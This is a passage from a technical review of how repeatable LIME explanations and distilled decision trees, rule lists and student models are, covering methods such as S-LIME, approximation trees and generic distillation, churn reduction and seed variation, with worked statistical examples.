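Z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for 5%.

Suppose the gap d is 0.02, s² = 0.5 and n = 1,000. Then √(2s²/n) is 0.0316, and the gap would have to exceed 0.052 to be secure at the 5% level. The gap is only 0.63 times 0.0316, so the estimated chance that a repeat would choose differently is about 26%.

The analyst can also estimate how many inputs would be enough. If the gap and the variance stay the same, n must increase by the factor (Z_α/Z_p)², where Z_p is d/√(2s²/n), or 0.632 in this example. The factor is 6.76, so the analyst needs about 6,800 inputs. If the gap were half as large, the analyst would need four times as many, or about 27,000. The measured gap may be smaller in the larger sample, so the analyst has to test again and may need still more inputs.

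The test can make a choice look more secure than it is, because the analyst picks the top two choices to compare after seeing the scores. If two features are exactly tied, one will still score higher in any given sample. In about 2% of samples the gap will be large enough to pass the test at the 5% level, even though a repeat would choose the other feature half the time. Repeating the test as the sample grows makes it more likely that a tied pair will pass at some point.

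Even when each split is unlikely to change, the student as a whole may still differ between repeats. If each of five splits has an independent 5% chance of changing, about 23% of repeats will differ somewhere. With 15 splits, about 54% will. There may also be more than two candidates for each split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker allow for this by adding up the estimated chances that each rival would win, which gives an upper limit on the chance of a change at that split.

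### What a stable explanation converges to

With enough inputs, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values, but the resulting explanation may be misleading. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that the coefficients converge for linear teachers and a version of LIME that divides each feature into bins. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so the explanation eventually stops jumping from one feature to another. In the limit, each coefficient is the teacher's slope for that feature multiplied by a factor, so features that the teacher ignores get a coefficient of zero.

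The factor causes trouble because it depends on the kernel width and on where the explained input falls within its bin. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 20 times on the teacher 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight irrelevant features added. They used 10,000 inputs and weights of exp(−D²/(2ν²)). With ν = 1, the limiting coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the teacher's slopes are 10 and −10. With ν = 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ disappeared.

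To see how a feature can vanish, consider the teacher f(x) = x with normally distributed inputs, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The explained input is x = 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The coefficient is the teacher's weighted average inside the bin minus its weighted average outside. Applying Garreau and von Luxburg's formula at three widths gives:

| Kernel width, ν | Average inside the bin | Average outside | Coefficient |
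|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.13 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

The teacher's output rises with x throughout. With a wide kernel, many of the inputs outside the bin are below it, so they lower the outside average. With a narrow kernel, most of the outside inputs that still carry much weight are just above the bin, because 0.5 is closer to its upper edge, so they raise the average. At a width of 0.69, the two effects cancel. All three coefficients assume unlimited draws, so they don't vary between repeats, but the sign still depends on the width.

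LIME's default software avoids this problem. It measures distance by counting how many features fall in a different bin, so for a linear teacher the width cancels out of the coefficients. But *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* finds that the default version produces artefacts that can make explanations misleading when the teacher divides the inputs into regions, as decision trees do.

Users therefore have to check stability alongside fidelity. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that high values on their indices show only that LIME's runs agree with each other, and the explanation may still be far from the model. *OptiLIME* (2020) adds R² to the two indices for this reason. Even with a good R², a user could not tell that the coefficient for x had the opposite sign to the teacher's slope, because the formula may correctly describe the difference between the bins. Running LIME at several widths,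 or comparing the teacher's outputs at 0.45 and 0.55, would reveal the problem.

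## Methods that make explanations and distilled trees repeatable

An analyst can build a stable student by testing each choice to see whether a repeat would make the same one, and drawing more inputs until it passes. The statistician Giles Hooker and his co-authors have applied this method first to distilled trees, then to LIME, and then to several kinds of student.

| Method | Student | Choice under test | Score that decides it |
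|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation trees (2018) | Decision tree | Each split | Gini index |
| S-LIME (2021) | LIME's formula | Each feature that enters | Correlation with the residual |
| Generic distillation (2022) | Trees, rule lists, formulas | The whole structure | Average loss against the teacher |

### Drawing new inputs at every split

An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows. If an analyst starts with 100,000 generated inputs and every split divides them evenly, each of the 16 nodes in the fifth layer receives only 6,250. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker avoid this by generating new inputs inside each node. Their algorithm handles a node as follows:

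1. List the candidate splits. For each feature, these are the midpoints between neighbouring values in the original training rows that reach the node.
2. Add random noise to those rows to generate inputs, discard any that fall outside the node, and query the teacher on the rest.
3. Find the split with the best Gini index, and estimate each rival's chance of beating it in a repeat. Drop the rivals that are clearly worse.
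4. If the remaining chances add up to more than α, generate more inputs and test again. Otherwise, make the split and move on to the two new nodes.

When two splits are very close, passing the test could take an almost unlimited number of inputs, so the analyst caps the number per node. At the cap, the algorithm takes whichever split is ahead, even though it has not passed the test.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker tried the method on eight data sets. They trained a random forest of 200 trees on each, then distilled each forest 100 times into a tree with up to six layers. They set α at 10% and the cap at 500,000 inputs per node. For comparison, they grew 100 trees, each from a single sample nine times the size of the training set, drawn once at the root. Two trees counted as the same only if all their features and thresholds matched.

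| Data set | Single sample: different trees | Single sample: most common tree | New inputs at each node: different trees | New inputs at each node: most common tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1% | 6 | 86% |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2% | 6 | 69% |
| Cars | 70 | 7% | 41 | 13% |
| Climate model | 100 | 1% | 4 | 86% |
| Abalone | 93 | 4% | 14 | 26% |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 1% | 9 | 68% |
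| Red wine | 100 | 1% | 26 | 18% |
| White wine | 100 | 1% | 25 | 30% |

Both kinds of tree agreed with the forest about equally often, on roughly 80% of inputs or more. A user who checked only fidelity would not have learned that a single-sample tree was one of 100 different trees.

The comparison favours the new method because it could use far more data. On the breast cancer data, the single sample contained 3,150 inputs, while the new method could draw up to 500,000 for each split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker acknowledge that a single sample would behave similarly if it were large enough to give every node as many inputs. Testing has the advantage of adding inputs where the choice of split is close.

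The cost can still be high. A six-layer tree has up to 31 splits, so it could need 15.5 million queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, that would cost $15,500, compared with $100 for a tree distilled from 100,000 inputs.

In a simulation with five features and a true function close to a decision tree, the method produced the same five-layer tree in all 100 repeats once the cap on inputs per node reached a million. With lower caps, it produced several different trees. The trees' agreement with the forest averaged 95% and hardly changed as the cap rose.

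### Stopping before the tree describes noise

A perfectly repeatable tree can still reproduce chance patterns in its teacher's training data. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker therefore added a rule for when to stop splitting, which works when the teacher is a random forest.

Each tree in the forest is trained on a random subsample of the training rows. An analyst can compare the trees trained on a particular row with those that were not, and so estimate how much the forest's predictions would vary with different training data. The stopping rule draws ten sets of ten inputs inside a node. It tests whether the forest's predictions within each set differ by more than this variation would explain, and averages the ten p-values. A large average suggests that further splits would fit noise.

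The rule worked well in a simulation where the outcome depended on a single threshold plus noise. It allowed the correct first split in 497 of 500 data sets and never allowed a second split.

On real data, the trees reached their depth limit before the rule had much effect. The data contain answers to the 88-question depression questionnaire, CAD-MDD, and clinical diagnoses for 836 people. The most common tree asks at most five questions and agrees with the forest in 90% of cases. The p-value was below 0.00001 at every split, so a deeper tree would probably have captured more of the forest's real structure. A clinic choosing a screening tool would also need to know how often the tree agrees with the diagnosis, which the 90% figure doesn't measure.

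The second case study used records of 7,214 defendants from the COMPAS data. Most of the tree's 15 splits use age or the number of prior offences. Race appears once, at a node that contains 918 defendants. The teacher was a forest trained to predict reoffending from the records, not the program that courts use, so the split on race is not a finding about COMPAS itself. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker don't report how often this tree recurred, so it is unclear whether that split would appear again if the method were repeated. At one of the other nodes the p-value was 0.06, which would fail a test at the usual 5% level.

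The stopping rule accounts for teacher variability only in setting the tree's depth. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker leave for future work the question of whether a forest trained on other data would lead to a different tree.

### Testing each feature that enters LIME's formula

Zhou and colleagues adapted the test to LIME in 2021, in a method called S-LIME. K-LASSO adds features one at a time, so S-LIME tests each addition by comparing the leading feature with the runner-up. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many inputs would be enough, draws a sample of that size and starts again from the first feature. If the required number exceeds a cap, it runs K-LASSO once on a sample of the maximum size, without testing.

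The experiments comparing LIME with S-LIME measured stability by running each method 20 times on the same case and averaging the Jaccard index over all pairs of runs. One case came from the breast cancer data, with a random forest as the teacher. Two others were hospital patients whose risk of sepsis was predicted by a recurrent neural network. That network takes 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, so LIME had 600 features to choose from. LIME always used 1,000 inputs, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the breast cancer case and up to 100,000 on the sepsis patients.

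| Features compared | Breast cancer: LIME | Breast cancer: S-LIME | Sepsis patient 1: LIME | Sepsis patient 1: S-LIME | Sepsis patient 2: LIME | Sepsis patient 2: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| First two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| First three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| First four | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
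| First five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The index ignores order, so it can rise from one row to the next. This happens for LIME on the breast cancer case, where the top two features swap places. For the first sepsis patient, S-LIME's scores of 0.89 and 1.0 show that every run selected the same five features, but the fourth and fifth sometimes changed places.

LIME's results for the sepsis patients were much worse. Two runs for the first patient typically shared only about two of their five features, and runs for the second patient shared fewer.

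On the breast cancer case, S-LIME produced only two explanations, which differed in the fifth feature. An index of 0.85 means 14 runs chose one feature and 6 chose the other. The two features, the tumour's mean radius and its worst concave points, have almost the same local effect. An analyst could report both as candidates for fifth place instead of running enough queries to separate them.

This breast cancer case was less stable than most. Over 50 cases from the same data, LIME's average index was 0.90 for the first feature and 0.80 for all five, and S-LIME raised these to 0.98 and 0.84. Over 50 sepsis patients, S-LIME raised the average index much more, from 0.54 to 1.0 for the first feature and from 0.34 to 0.99 for all five.

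The type of teacher also affects repeatability. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the forest with a support vector machine, LIME's index for five features on one breast cancer case was only 0.18. S-LIME raised it to 0.67 but needed a cap of 100,000 inputs.

These experiments show that more inputs make explanations more stable. They do not include LIME with a fixed sample of 10,000 or 100,000 inputs, so they do not show how many queries S-LIME saves compared with always drawing a large sample.

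A stable order is not necessarily the right one either. In another experiment, the teacher was a known formula:

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.05)² + 5.2x₄ + 5x₅

At the explained input, where x₁ is 0.51, x₂ is 0.49 and the others are 0.5, the slopes are 18 for x₃, 11.3 for x₂, 10.9 for x₁, 5.2 for x₄ and 5 for x₅. LIME's index fell to 0.82 for the first two features and 0.79 for the first four, where the cutoff separates features with nearly equal slopes. S-LIME scored 1.0 throughout. But Zhou and colleagues expected x₁ to come before x₂, the reverse of their order by slope, and they don't report which order S-LIME produced.

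Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit a recurrent network, even if repeated runs select the same features.

### Comparing whole students

Both of these methods rely on a student that grows one step at a time. Many students do not. For example, an algorithm may search for a complete list of rules, with no sequence of choices to test. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, therefore compare finished students. For decision trees, the procedure is:

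1. Generate 100 separate pseudo-samples and fit a tree to each. Group together the trees that use the same feature at every split, whatever their thresholds.
2. Draw a new pseudo-sample and calculate each tree's average loss against the teacher. The tree with the smallest loss represents its group.
3. Take the best group as the leader. Estimate each rival's chance of beating it on another sample, and add up these chances.
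4. If the total is above 5%, increase the sample size and return to step 1. Stop when the total falls below 5% or the sample reaches 100,000 inputs.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker applied this to three kinds of student. The first was a decision tree with three layers of splits. The second was a falling rule list, a series of if-then rules in order of decreasing risk. One such list gives a breast lump a 90% risk of malignancy if its margin is ill-defined and the patient is 60 or older. It gives 82% to other lumps with an irregular shape, 45% to the remaining ones with a spiculated (spiky) margin, and 6% to the rest. The third was a formula found by symbolic regression, which changes and recombines candidate formulas over many generations and keeps those that fit best.

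The teacher was a random forest trained on either 961 mammography records or the breast cancer data. The researchers kept each forest fixed and repeated the distillation 100 times. The table shows how often the most common tree structure occurred, first with 1,000 inputs and no test, then with the test.

| Student | Mammography, no test | Mammography, with test | Breast cancer, no test | Breast cancer, with test |
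|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| Falling rule list | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

The most common structure in small samples is not always the most common in large ones. On the mammography data, the rule list that reached 94% with the test ranked third without it, at 19%. An analyst who repeated the distillation at 1,000 inputs and kept the most frequent list would have chosen a different one.

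The shares also depend on what counts as the same structure. Trees with different thresholds count as identical if their features match, and so do formulas that differ only in their coefficients. A reader could therefore draw different conclusions from two students that are counted as the same in the table. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker used a stricter definition for approximation trees, which also required the thresholds to match.

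The test can only choose among structures the search has found. Ten candidate trees were enough for good results because each came from its own pseudo-sample. Symbolic regression needed at least 10,000 candidate formulas because a smaller population easily got stuck on poor formulas.

### Where the test on whole students fails

On the breast cancer data, the method stopped helping when the trees could have up to seven layers of splits. A three-layer tree has 7 splits, so with 30 features there are about 22 billion ways (30⁷) to assign a feature to each split. A seven-layer tree has up to 127 splits. Many of the resulting trees predict almost equally well, and telling them apart would take more inputs than the researchers could feasibly generate.

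Zhou, Xu and Hooker also derive an upper limit on the next sample size that the test would require. This limit grows slightly faster than the square of the number of candidate structures. They recommend limiting the student's complexity, which also makes it easier to read.

Exact ties are a problem even for small trees. When two trees use the same features in opposite orders and make the same predictions, the true gap in loss between them is zero, so no number of inputs is enough to choose between them reliably.

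The sampling distribution also affects stability. Zhou, Xu and Hooker normally generated inputs by adding noise to real rows. When they instead drew every feature independently, three-layer trees became more stable, while deeper trees were about as stable as before or slightly less so. Independent draws cover more of the input space, including regions where two candidate trees disagree, which makes the trees easier to tell apart. But those disagreements may involve combinations of features that never occur in practice, so an analyst who uses independent draws only to get a more repeatable tree could end up choosing it for its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

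### How the three methods compare

Zhou, Xu and Hooker ran the two earlier methods on the same data, with a cap of 100,000 inputs. The table shows the share of 100 runs that produced the most common result.

| Method | Mammography | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation trees | 80% | 14% |
| S-LIME | 55% | 93% |
| Generic distillation, trees | 100% | 94% |

The researchers were comparing their own method with approximation trees and S-LIME, although Hooker had helped develop all three. They suggest that the other two do worse because each decision depends on earlier ones, which makes it harder to control the overall chance of a change.

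The figures for S-LIME are not directly comparable with the others because they concern an ordered list of five features that explains one prediction, while the other two rows concern trees that cover the whole model. Differences in order also account for much of the apparent instability. If order is ignored, S-LIME's shares rise to 81% on the mammography data and 100% on the breast cancer data, where all 100 runs selected the same five features but 7 runs reversed the third and fourth.

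The 14% for approximation trees is much lower than the 69% in Zhou, Zhou and Hooker's own experiments on the breast cancer data. The trees in their experiments were deeper and had to match in their thresholds as well, which should have made agreement harder. But the cap was five times higher, and the two studies used different forests and added different amounts of noise to the inputs. A method's stability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

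Generic distillation compares complete student models, so it is the natural choice for rule lists and formulas. For a deep tree, testing each split is more practical, because the number of candidate splits at a node stays manageable even when there are too many possible trees to compare.

### Repeating each split and taking a vote

In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) choose each split by repetition instead of a test. They draw a fresh pseudo-sample inside a node, fit a tree with a single split, and repeat this about 100 times. They then choose the feature selected most often and the most common threshold for that feature. First-level stability is their term for the share of repeats in which each feature is selected, and second-level stability is the spread of the thresholds once the feature is fixed.

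Voting makes the choice of split much more repeatable. Suppose debt is chosen over missed payments in 60% of single repeats. A second analyst who fits only one split would choose missed payments 40% of the time, but one who takes a vote over 100 repeats would choose it only about 2% of the time. Pooling all the inputs and fitting one split would lower that to about 0.6%, if the gap between the two scores is normally distributed. But the votes also show how close the choice was, which a single fit does not.

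Lu and Lee also wanted to know when a split settles down as the pseudo-sample grows. They prove that it converges on the best split under three assumptions:

- There is only one best split.
- The analyst draws inputs uniformly at random.
- The algorithm searches all features and observed values for the best split at each node.

They argue that exact ties are rare in practice and harmless when they occur, since either split is then a reasonable choice. This holds for predictions but is less reassuring for an auditor who reads meaning into the order of the splits. Near-ties are also much more common than exact ones, and they still cause variation in a finite sample, which a proof about unlimited inputs does not rule out.

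*Distillation Decision Tree* (Lu and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives a convergence rate of 1/n for n inputs, so ten times as many inputs make the threshold ten times as precise. If a feature ranges from a to b, an approximate 95% interval for the best threshold extends 3(b − a)/(2n) on either side of the fitted one. In the low-income branch of the loan model, debts range from $0 to $40,000 and the bank's decision changes at $15,000. With 1,000 inputs, the interval extends only $60 on either side.

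This rate applies when the teacher's output jumps, because only the inputs next to the jump determine the threshold. It doesn't apply to a tree fitted to the loan model's probabilities, which fall steadily with debt in the same branch. The best split there is at $20,000, but the fitted threshold depends on the average output on each side, and the sampling error in those averages shrinks only with the square root of n. With 1,000 inputs, about 95% of fitted thresholds would fall within $700 of the best one, a range roughly twelve times as wide as the formula gives. Lu and Lee's proof avoids most of this error by weighting each input by its distance from its neighbour, but standard tree-growing software weights all inputs equally. Lu and Lee checked the interval on a step function, where it worked as intended from about 500 inputs.

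Their main simulation used a complicated function of two features. They trained a random forest on 50 observations and distilled it into a tree whose top nine splits were meant to be read. In repeated sampling, eight of these splits used the same feature every time, and the ninth did so 97% of the time. This is an easier test than the breast cancer data, because only two features were available for each split.

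The distilled tree was also more accurate. Lu and Lee compared it with a nine-split tree fitted to all 2,601 values of the function. The distilled tree's mean squared error was 6.95, while it was 14.56 for an ordinary tree grown from the 50 observations. The distilled tree also generally did better in 100 repetitions. Much of this gain probably comes from the forest, which estimated the function better than the ordinary tree did.

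Repeating every split 100 times would be too slow for a large tree, so Lu and Lee apply the vote only to the top splits, which people will read, and grow large ordinary subtrees below them to improve fidelity. This leaves part of the student unexplained. They measure how much of the tree's total reduction in error comes from the top splits. For Boston house prices, the share was 74.5% when the teacher was a random forest but only 26.3% when it was a support vector machine. In the second case, a reader who studied only the top splits would miss most of what determines the tree's predictions.

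Lu and Lee say in the 2025 version that the uniform draws work well with fewer than 20 continuous features, and they suggest looking for other ways to sample when there are more.

### Other ways to stabilise LIME

S-LIME changes only the number of inputs that LIME samples from the neighbourhood. Other versions of LIME change the neighbourhood, how LIME samples from it, or what LIME reports to the user.

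DLIME removes LIME's random draws. Zhou and colleagues explain in *S-LIME* that it uses hierarchical clustering to group similar rows of the training data and takes the explained case's neighbours from these groups. Every run then gives the same explanation. The method needs access to the training data, and it works poorly when few real rows lie near the case. Its stability can also be misleading, because another training set of the same size could produce different neighbours and a different explanation. Fixing LIME's random seed would also make every run identical, but the explanation would still depend on an arbitrary sample, and DLIME has the advantage of using realistic inputs.

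OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity. Zhou and colleagues object that choosing a width this way does not make LIME more stable at any given width. The width also determines what the explanation describes, as the loan example showed. An analyst who needs to know the effect of small changes in debt should therefore choose the width first and keep it, increasing the number of inputs if the explanation is unstable.

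A Bayesian version of LIME estimates the explanation and reports how uncertain that estimate is. Zhou and colleagues regard S-LIME as its counterpart in classical statistics, with the advantage that it doesn't require a prior distribution. The Bayesian version is more informative when two features are nearly tied, because the user can see that the data don't show which one matters more. In that case, S-LIME would keep drawing inputs up to its cap and then choose one of the two.

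GLIME makes better use of each query because it draws inputs directly from the weighting kernel, so they all count equally. This matters most when the kernel is narrow and there are many features. In the earlier example with ten features and a kernel width of 0.5, all 5,000 draws would have contributed fully to the fit, instead of the equivalent of about 2 draws.

An analyst could combine these remedies by fixing the kernel width to suit the question, drawing inputs from the kernel as GLIME does, and using S-LIME's test to decide when there are enough inputs. The test would then need fewer queries in cases where distance weights would have given most of the sample almost no influence. If two features had equal effects near the explained case, the test would still reach its cap, and the most useful explanation would name both features.

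## Which stability concerns carry over

LIME's explanations vary between runs, and distillation also fits a student to a teacher's answers, so it seems to follow that distilled students vary too. Repeated trees and rule lists bear this out. But the inference depends on three conditions, which many distilled students don't meet:

- The analyst draws new inputs for each repeat.
- The student can't match the teacher exactly, or has to choose between features or splits that are almost equally good.
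- Someone draws conclusions from the student's structure.

LIME normally meets all three conditions, and so does a short decision tree grown from freshly generated inputs. A small network trained on a fixed set of images doesn't, because its inputs stay the same and nobody reads its weights. It may still vary between runs because it starts from random weights, which LIME doesn't use.

### Students that fit exactly

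Cui and Pei (2026) prove in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that students don't vary when the teacher is a linear regression and each student is a linear regression fitted to the teacher's outputs on a random resample of the training rows. Every output lies on one plane, as with the low-income applicants in the loan example, so each fit recovers that plane. In their experiment on Boston house prices, linear students didn't vary, but neural-network students did, though less as the resamples grew.

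This protection disappears when the teacher's answers vary randomly. Language models usually sample each word from their predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Cui and Pei show that if a linear teacher's outputs contain noise, the variance between linear students is proportional to the variance of that noise. Averaging five independent answers to each input would therefore cut the variance between students to a fifth.

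*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists three ways to test whether an explanation is robust: changing the input, the model or the settings. The table adds three sources of variation that remain even when these are fixed.

| Source of variation | LIME's formula | Interpretive student | Compression student |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pseudo-sample | Can change the explanation; more inputs help | Can change splits or rules; more inputs help, except with exact ties | Can change individual predictions |
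| Random teacher answers | Add noise to the coefficients | Add noise to the choice of splits | Can change individual predictions |
| Random steps in fitting | None | Matter for random searches, such as symbolic regression | Can change individual predictions, even with fixed inputs |
| Different settings | Can change what the explanation describes | Can change the size and shape of the tree | Can change accuracy and fidelity |
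| Retrained teacher | Can change the explanation | Can change the structure | Can change individual predictions |
| Slightly changed input | New student, possibly a new explanation | Same student, possibly another leaf | Same student, possibly another prediction |

### When chance may shape a tree

A tree's structure has to be reproducible if people use the tree to learn about the teacher. Reproducibility matters less when the tree replaces the teacher. As Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out in the introduction to their work on approximation trees, such a tree can reasonably explain its own predictions even if chance partly determined its structure.

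Suppose a bank distils its loan model twice and gets two trees with one split each. One refuses applicants with debts above $15,000, and the other refuses applicants who repay more than $300 a month. People with large debts usually have large repayments, so the trees make the same decision for 98 applicants out of 100. Both refuse an applicant who owes $18,000 and repays $360 a month.

If the bank uses the first tree to make its decisions, debt is the reason for the refusal. The applicant could lower the monthly repayments by spreading them over more years, but the loan would still be refused. If the bank had chosen the second tree, the same step could have secured the loan. Each tree correctly explains its own decisions, even though another run might have produced the other tree.

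If the original model still makes the decisions, the applicant needs to know whether that model uses debt or repayments. The trees give conflicting answers, and the 98% agreement between them doesn't show which is right. Even a tree that came out the same every time could use the wrong variable. To find out, the analyst would have to query the original model on applicants with large debts and small repayments, and the reverse.

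In Zhou, Zhou and Hooker's simulation, too, low caps on inputs made the trees' structure vary between repeats but hardly affected their agreement with the forest.

The distinction has a limit, because a rule can accurately explain its own decisions and still be a bad rule. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recounts an earlier study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every data point, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A bank that deploys the first tree it trains leaves this kind of choice to chance, when it could compare several candidates and choose one deliberately. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) reduce the disagreements among equally accurate models, then propose distilling the reconciled predictions into a single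 interpretable model for deployment.

Models with different structures don't always agree as closely as the two loan trees did. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined pools of similarly accurate models that predict reoffending. All the models in a pool agreed on nearly 70% of cases, and most disagreements concerned people close to the decision threshold. Student models that imitate one teacher may agree more often than these models, which learned from recorded outcomes.

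Similar structures don't guarantee similar behaviour either. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) compared rules extracted from agents that had independently learned the same task by trial and error. The overlap between two agents' rules did not predict how often the agents behaved alike. An analyst therefore has to measure agreement in structure and in predictions separately.

### What can vary when nobody reads the weights

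Users of a compression student depend on its individual predictions, even though they don't see its weights. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on any single medical model exposes some patients to predictions that depend on a random seed. Another seed could have produced an equally accurate model that gave those patients different predictions.

Two students can disagree on new inputs even if they fit all the teacher's collected answers perfectly. *TISD* (2026), a study of language models, derives how far apart they can be when each student is a linear correction to a model's scores and the size of the correction has a limit B. The possible predictions at a new input ψ are

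ψᵀu₀ ± √(B² − ‖u₀‖²) × ‖(I − P)ψ‖

Here u₀ is the smallest correction that fits the collected answers. The last factor is the length of ψ's component in directions the collected inputs did not cover.

For example, suppose a student has one coefficient for feature a and one for feature b, but b was zero in every collected input. The answers fix the coefficient of a at 0.6, but if B is 1, the coefficient of b can be anything from −0.8 to 0.8. All these students predict 0.6 when a = 1 and b = 0, but their predictions range from 0.2 to 1.0 when a = 1 and b = 0.5. More inputs with b = 0 would not narrow this range, but one exact answer at an input with nonzero b would determine the remaining coefficient.

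Training can also produce different students even when the collected answers favour one solution, since Stanton and colleagues found that optimisation often fails to find a student that matches the teacher. To test how much the starting weights matter, Cui and Pei multiplied the initial weights of small networks by random factors and distilled the networks again on the Boston data. The average error and its spread hardly changed as the factors grew more variable, so Cui and Pei conclude that a single run is often enough for small students with a consistent teacher.

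Language models were much more sensitive. Cui and Pei used biomedical questions to distill GPT-2 into a smaller model, DistilGPT2. Even small changes to the student's starting weights could make its answers less similar to the teacher's and substantially increase the variation between students. Twenty students with the same starting weights that learned from the same teacher answers were nearly alike.

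Training these students on more teacher answers per question did not make them more alike. The variance between them was 0.015 with one answer, 0.016 with three and 0.017 with five. Cui and Pei nevertheless describe the students trained on several answers as substantially more stable. The extra answers did improve quality, raising average similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to between 0.353 and 0.365. The measure compares numerical summaries of each answer's meaning, so it doesn't measure how often two students contradict each other.

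More recent studies of language models usually report benchmark scores for several training seeds. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) distilled a larger teacher into Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters), and *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used the same model as both teacher and student. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and the average across all of each study's mathematics tests.

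| Study | AIME 2024, three seeds | Average over all tests, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* | 48.33, 45.83, 43.33 | 47.65, 47.05, 47.42 |
| *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* | 45.8, 49.2, 41.7 | 35.3, 35.9, 34.6 |

The averages are steady, but the scores on the single competition differ by 5.0 and 7.5 points, or about one and a half and two problems. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similarly steady average when a 4-billion-parameter model is distilled into a 1.7-billion-parameter one by a standard method. The average over five tests was 44.44%, with a variation of 0.16 points across three seeds.

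Student models with similar average scores may solve different problems, so anyone replacing one with another should compare their answers question by question.

### Distillation as a cure for changing predictions

Distillation can also make predictions more stable. When a company updates a model, some predictions change without becoming more accurate. Engineers call this churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it can needlessly disrupt systems built around the original model.

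Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, looked for the most accurate new model whose outputs stay within a set distance of the old model's. They prove that the ideal solution is

new output = λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × old output

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much change the company allows. A network can approximate this by training on the same mixture of true labels and old outputs, which amounts to distillation with the old model as the teacher.

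Suppose an old loan model gives an applicant a 0.60 probability of repaying and the true probability is 0.30. With λ = 0.25, the new output is 0.525, so a bank that lends at 0.50 or above still approves the loan. With λ = 0.5, the new output is 0.45 and the bank rejects it. The smaller λ keeps churn low but preserves the old model's mistake.

Jiang and colleagues trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on those examples plus another 1,000. They compared only new models that were at least as accurate as a network trained from scratch. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch changed 52.0% of the old model's predictions, and a distilled network changed 29.1%. On the Adult data set, the corresponding figures were 6.3% and 4.4%. The CIFAR-10 figures are high partly because 2,000 photographs are very few for learning that task.

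Churn compares a new model with a particular old one, whereas the seed experiments compare new students with each other. Jiang and colleagues point out that these are separate problems. Training two networks to agree with each other, which others had proposed to reduce variation between repeats, lowered churn on CIFAR-10 only to 44.6%. Low churn still limits variation between repeats, just as fidelity to a shared teacher does.

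### Small changes to the input

Some concerns about LIME transfer badly because LIME fits a new student for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much explanations of nearly identical inputs differ. If e(x) is the list of coefficients that explains input x, their measure is the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ close to x. For the loan applicant whose debt coefficient changed from +0.07 to −0.07 when the debt rose from $20,000 to $20,001, the ratio is at least 0.14 per dollar.

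LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs. On handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the network's predictions but sometimes changed LIME's explanations a lot. Methods that don't fit a student model had the same problem to a lesser degree. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two almost indistinguishable photographs of a dog whose saliency maps looked very different, even though the network gave the same breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other.

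Part of the difference between two LIME explanations can come from the random draws. If redrawing alone changes a coefficient by 0.02 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio of explanation change to input change is 20 even if the input change had no effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore first ran each explanation method repeatedly on unchanged inputs to measure this background variation. It then grouped numerical values into bins and checked whether the explanations changed by more than that. The change in LIME's coefficient for age exceeded the background variation in only two of six conditions. For KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by including and excluding features in random combinations, the change exceeded it in all six.

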